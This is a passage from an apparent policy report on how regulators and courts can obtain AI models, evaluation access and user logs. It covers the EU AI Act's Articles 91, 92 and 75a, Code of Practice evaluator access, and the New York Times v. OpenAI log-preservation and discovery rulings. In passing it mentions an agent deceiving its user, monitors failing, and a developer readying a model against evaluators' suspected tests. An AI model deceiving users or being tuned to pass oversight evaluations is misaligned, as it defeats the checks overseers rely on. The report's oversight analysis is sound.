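According to its *Article 91* page, the European Commission can begin by asking a provider for the documentation that the Act requires, or for any additional information it needs to assess whether the provider is complying. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, specify the information required, and warn of the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, can ask the Commission to send a request if the panel needs the information for its own work.

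Article 92, as given on the European Commission's page, allows the AI Office to evaluate a model after consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. The office may do this if the information it got under Article 91 is insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger large enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

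Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes information requests as the foundation of enforcement, because the AI Office can't judge compliance without knowing what models can do and how their developers trained them. The office can skip this step and go straight to an evaluation if the scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. This exception is sensible because a developer could otherwise delay an urgent evaluation by answering requests slowly.

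### What the Commission can demand in an evaluation

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, is much more specific about the "other technical means" that Article 92 leaves vague. Access may include the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and alter the system's state while using it. It may extend to every level of access that the provider gives its employees, and further. The provider may not impose technical or other limits that would seriously hinder the evaluation.

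The Commission can therefore order a company to provide the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised but OpenAI's assessors didn't get. The access must suit the aim of the evaluation, and the Commission's decision must name the tools, components, conditions and deadline. An evaluation of whether a model can help with a cyberattack might justify access to a version without safeguards, but probably not a search through the company's personnel files.

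The Commission may also require the provider to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation. Developers normally log evaluators' sessions, as in Gomez and colleagues' clean room, to help detect stolen accounts and leaks. But a developer that can read an evaluator's prompts also learns which dangers the evaluator suspects, and could prepare the model for the next round. The Commission could partly make up for the lost security by keeping its own record of the session that the provider cannot access.

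The rules on experts are stricter than those in the voluntary programmes. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether they share ownership, management, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they have had contracts with that provider or another in at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo and Transluce would all have contracts to declare. Such contracts don't necessarily disqualify an expert, but people with long experience inside AI companies will often have the most ties to explain. The provider can object to an expert in writing, and the Commission can end the appointment if the objection proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. The provider can't veto an expert, whereas OpenAI must approve every member of Transluce's team.

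This access is deep, but it is limited to the model. The regulation's list doesn't include customers' conversations or tool-call logs, and it would be hard to argue that they are elements of the model. An information request under Article 91 seems a better way to get them, because it can cover any information needed to assess compliance. The regulation also provides for companies to share information in real time or close to it, with the Commission setting the method and duration. A continuous feed of alert counts would fit this provision, and it would show a sudden rise in alerts without exposing anyone's conversation.

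### Inspections and orders to keep data

The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office stronger powers over products and made it the only supervisor of most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. These should include OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude app. The AI Office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. A separate company that deploys such a system generally remains under national supervision.

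For these products, the AI Office can send a simple request, which the company can decline, but any answer it gives must be correct. If the office makes the request by formal decision, the company must answer or face a fine. The office can also inspect the company remotely or on site, examine and copy its data and records, seal rooms, and ask staff for explanations. If national law requires a judge's permission to enter a building, the judge checks that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive but cannot demand the office's case file.

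The power to question staff would have helped the Hugging Face investigators. Apollo needs OpenAI's approval to talk to staff, but an inspector can question them under a legal procedure and record their answers. Employees are in a better position when they are answering an official demand than when they have to judge how much an outside assessor ought to know.

The office may also order a company to keep all the data and documents it considers necessary for assessing compliance. Such an order addresses the most common obstacle to investigating a deployed system, which is that the logs expire before anyone has decided whether to read them. Because an order can only save data that still exists, the office has to issue it before the normal retention period ends.

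A company that resists an inspection or a binding request can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be about €2.7 million a day. Inspectors can enter premises only in the EU, so the office would have to rely on remote inspection and the threat of penalties for the leading American developers, which have their headquarters elsewhere.

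The powers compare as follows:

| Power | What the authority can obtain | What it has to justify | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 21 | Logs of high-risk systems | A reasoned request | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 74, documents and data | Documentation and training, validation and test data | Relevance and need | Applies, but most high-risk duties haven't started |
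| Article 74, code | Source code | Need, after other checks have proved insufficient | The same |
| Article 91 | Documents and other information about a general-purpose model | Need, to assess compliance | In force |
| Article 92 | The model itself, including weights and code | Insufficient information, or a systemic risk to investigate | In force |
| Article 75a | Copies of records, explanations from staff, orders to keep data | A stated purpose; a judge's permission where national law requires it | In force for products the AI Office supervises |

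Deeper access generally requires a stronger reason, but there are exceptions. For example, the AI Office can use its powers over products before it formally opens an investigation. The powers already in force are only months old, so any judgement of them rests mainly on their wording.

The Act probably wouldn't give regulators access to the logs in the case of the misdirected bridge tender. An office assistant that sends email isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the Act wouldn't require anyone to keep its logs for six months. If the developer had also built the underlying model, the AI Office could order it to preserve the logs and could copy them, but only to check compliance with a duty in the Act, and sending a file to the wrong person may not breach one. Providers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents, but a single lost tender would hardly count as one. The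 AI Office might have no grounds to inspect the logs without evidence that a hundred firms had received the same malicious email, and that evidence would be in the logs.

### Who sees what the regulator collects

Everyone who applies the Act has a duty of confidentiality. According to *Article 78 Confidentiality*, a page by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, this duty protects trade secrets and source code in particular. The European Commission's *Recital 167* page adds national security and the integrity of legal proceedings. Authorities may demand only the data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The Commission's appointed experts must meet similar standards.

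If the Commission provisionally finds that a provider has broken the rules, the provider may see the evidence against it. Some of that evidence may come from a competitor or a customer, so the implementing regulation divides access into tiers. The provider receives every document mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed. A limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read nearly the whole file without redactions, if necessary only at the Commission's offices. They may not show it to the provider, and they may use it only for the case and related proceedings. If one of them goes to work for the provider or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end, the Commission must receive the terms of the job and an assurance that the person no longer has access to the restricted documents.

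The Commission can require anyone who claims that a passage is secret to justify the claim document by document and to supply a redacted version with a short description of each redaction. If they don't, it may treat the information as not confidential. It can also overrule a claim after giving at least a week's notice and hearing objections. Under Anthropic's scheme, the company makes the final decision on whether a passage falls into a category it may redact. Even a brief description of a redaction, such as "number of sessions in which the monitor failed", would give a reader far more information than a blacked-out passage.

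The public learns less from compelled access than from a good voluntary assessment. METR can publish what it learns at Anthropic, subject to redactions, while an expert working for the Commission must keep their findings confidential. When the AI Office decides a case about a product, it publishes the company's name and the main content of the decision. Unlike METR, the Commission can keep a dangerous model off the market in an emergency while it investigates.

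### The Code of Practice

Most routine outside testing in Europe will probably happen under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers sign it voluntarily and can use it to show they are meeting their duties. The Digital Omnibus notes that such codes have limited legal effect and don't create a presumption that a signatory complies.

For models with systemic risk, the code generally expects independent evaluation before release. After release, signatories should give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories don't have to provide this access if the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed. The code also protects evaluators from retaliation and bars developers from training on the evaluators'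 tests without permission.

Charnock and colleagues designed their three levels to fill the gap left by the code's call for "appropriate" access. A regulator could use those levels to ask why a developer had offered less than its competitors. But both the levels and the code's terms for outside evaluators concern access to the model, so an evaluator can satisfy all of the code's terms without learning what happened in any customer's session.

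### The order to keep deleted conversations

American courts can obtain such sessions without a law specific to AI. In a civil lawsuit, each side can make the other hand over evidence relevant to the claims, a process called discovery. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they used its articles without permission and that ChatGPT could reproduce them. A federal court in Manhattan later combined the case with others, including suits by the Daily News and Mother Jones's parent organisation.

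The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's output logs and worried that OpenAI was deleting evidence. People who had used the chatbot to get around a newspaper's paywall might be especially likely to erase their conversations. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and set apart all output logs it would otherwise delete, until further order from the court. The order covered conversations that users had asked OpenAI to delete and those that privacy laws might require it to delete.

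The order suspended OpenAI's 30-day deletion promise for most of its users. OpenAI said the order affected the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and ordinary API customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero retention. The company kept the logs in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access. It objected that the order overrode its users' choices. Individual users tried to intervene to protect their privacy, but the court turned them down.

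The parties later agreed to end OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs, effective 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved, including conversations that users had deleted that summer.

### Twenty million conversations

The newspapers also wanted to read a sample of older conversations. They had asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million, drawn from December 2022 to November 2024. It began removing names and other identifying details from the sample. In October 2025 it proposed instead to search the sample itself and hand over only conversations that appeared to involve the plaintiffs' work.

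On 7 November, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole de-identified sample. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, arguing that 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case and that removing names doesn't make a private conversation harmless. The second argument is strong, because each record in the sample was a complete conversation, and someone who describes an illness, a divorce and a job in a small town may be recognisable without a name.

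The judge refused on 2 December, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. The judges accepted that users had a real interest in privacy, but thought three safeguards protected it enough: the sample was a small part of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order restricted who could see the logs and how they could use them. Judge Stein also distinguished the logs from secretly recorded telephone calls, because users had given their messages to OpenAI voluntarily.

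The court rejected OpenAI's search because it would have left out evidence the newspapers needed to contest OpenAI's defence of fair use, a rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Conversations that contained no newspaper text could still be evidence on fair use, for instance by showing how often people used ChatGPT for other things. If OpenAI's percentage was right, a search would have delivered about 2,000 conversations and left out the 19,998,000 needed for comparison. The judges also held that the law didn't require them to choose the least intrusive form of discovery.

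OpenAI's proposal resembled an audit interface. It failed here because OpenAI would have controlled the search and the search terms were too narrow for the question. A better design might have let the newspapers' experts run queries agreed with OpenAI on all 20 million logs in a controlled environment, and open the text only where a result needed checking. That would have exposed fewer conversations, though lawyers preparing for trial might reasonably have objected to needing their opponent's approval for their queries.

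The newspapers want to win a case about copying and have no duty to look for dangerous advice or misbehaving agents. If one of their experts noticed an agent deceiving its user, the protective order would limit whom the expert could tell. The sample ends in November 2024, so it would also be a poor guide to current models.

A provider's promise to delete conversations holds only until a court orders it to keep them, and users may have no say in the dispute. In this case, customers with zero retention were better protected because OpenAI had no stored text to preserve. A safety programme that keeps everyone's conversations for longer would give more evidence to investigators, but also to anyone who later sues the company.
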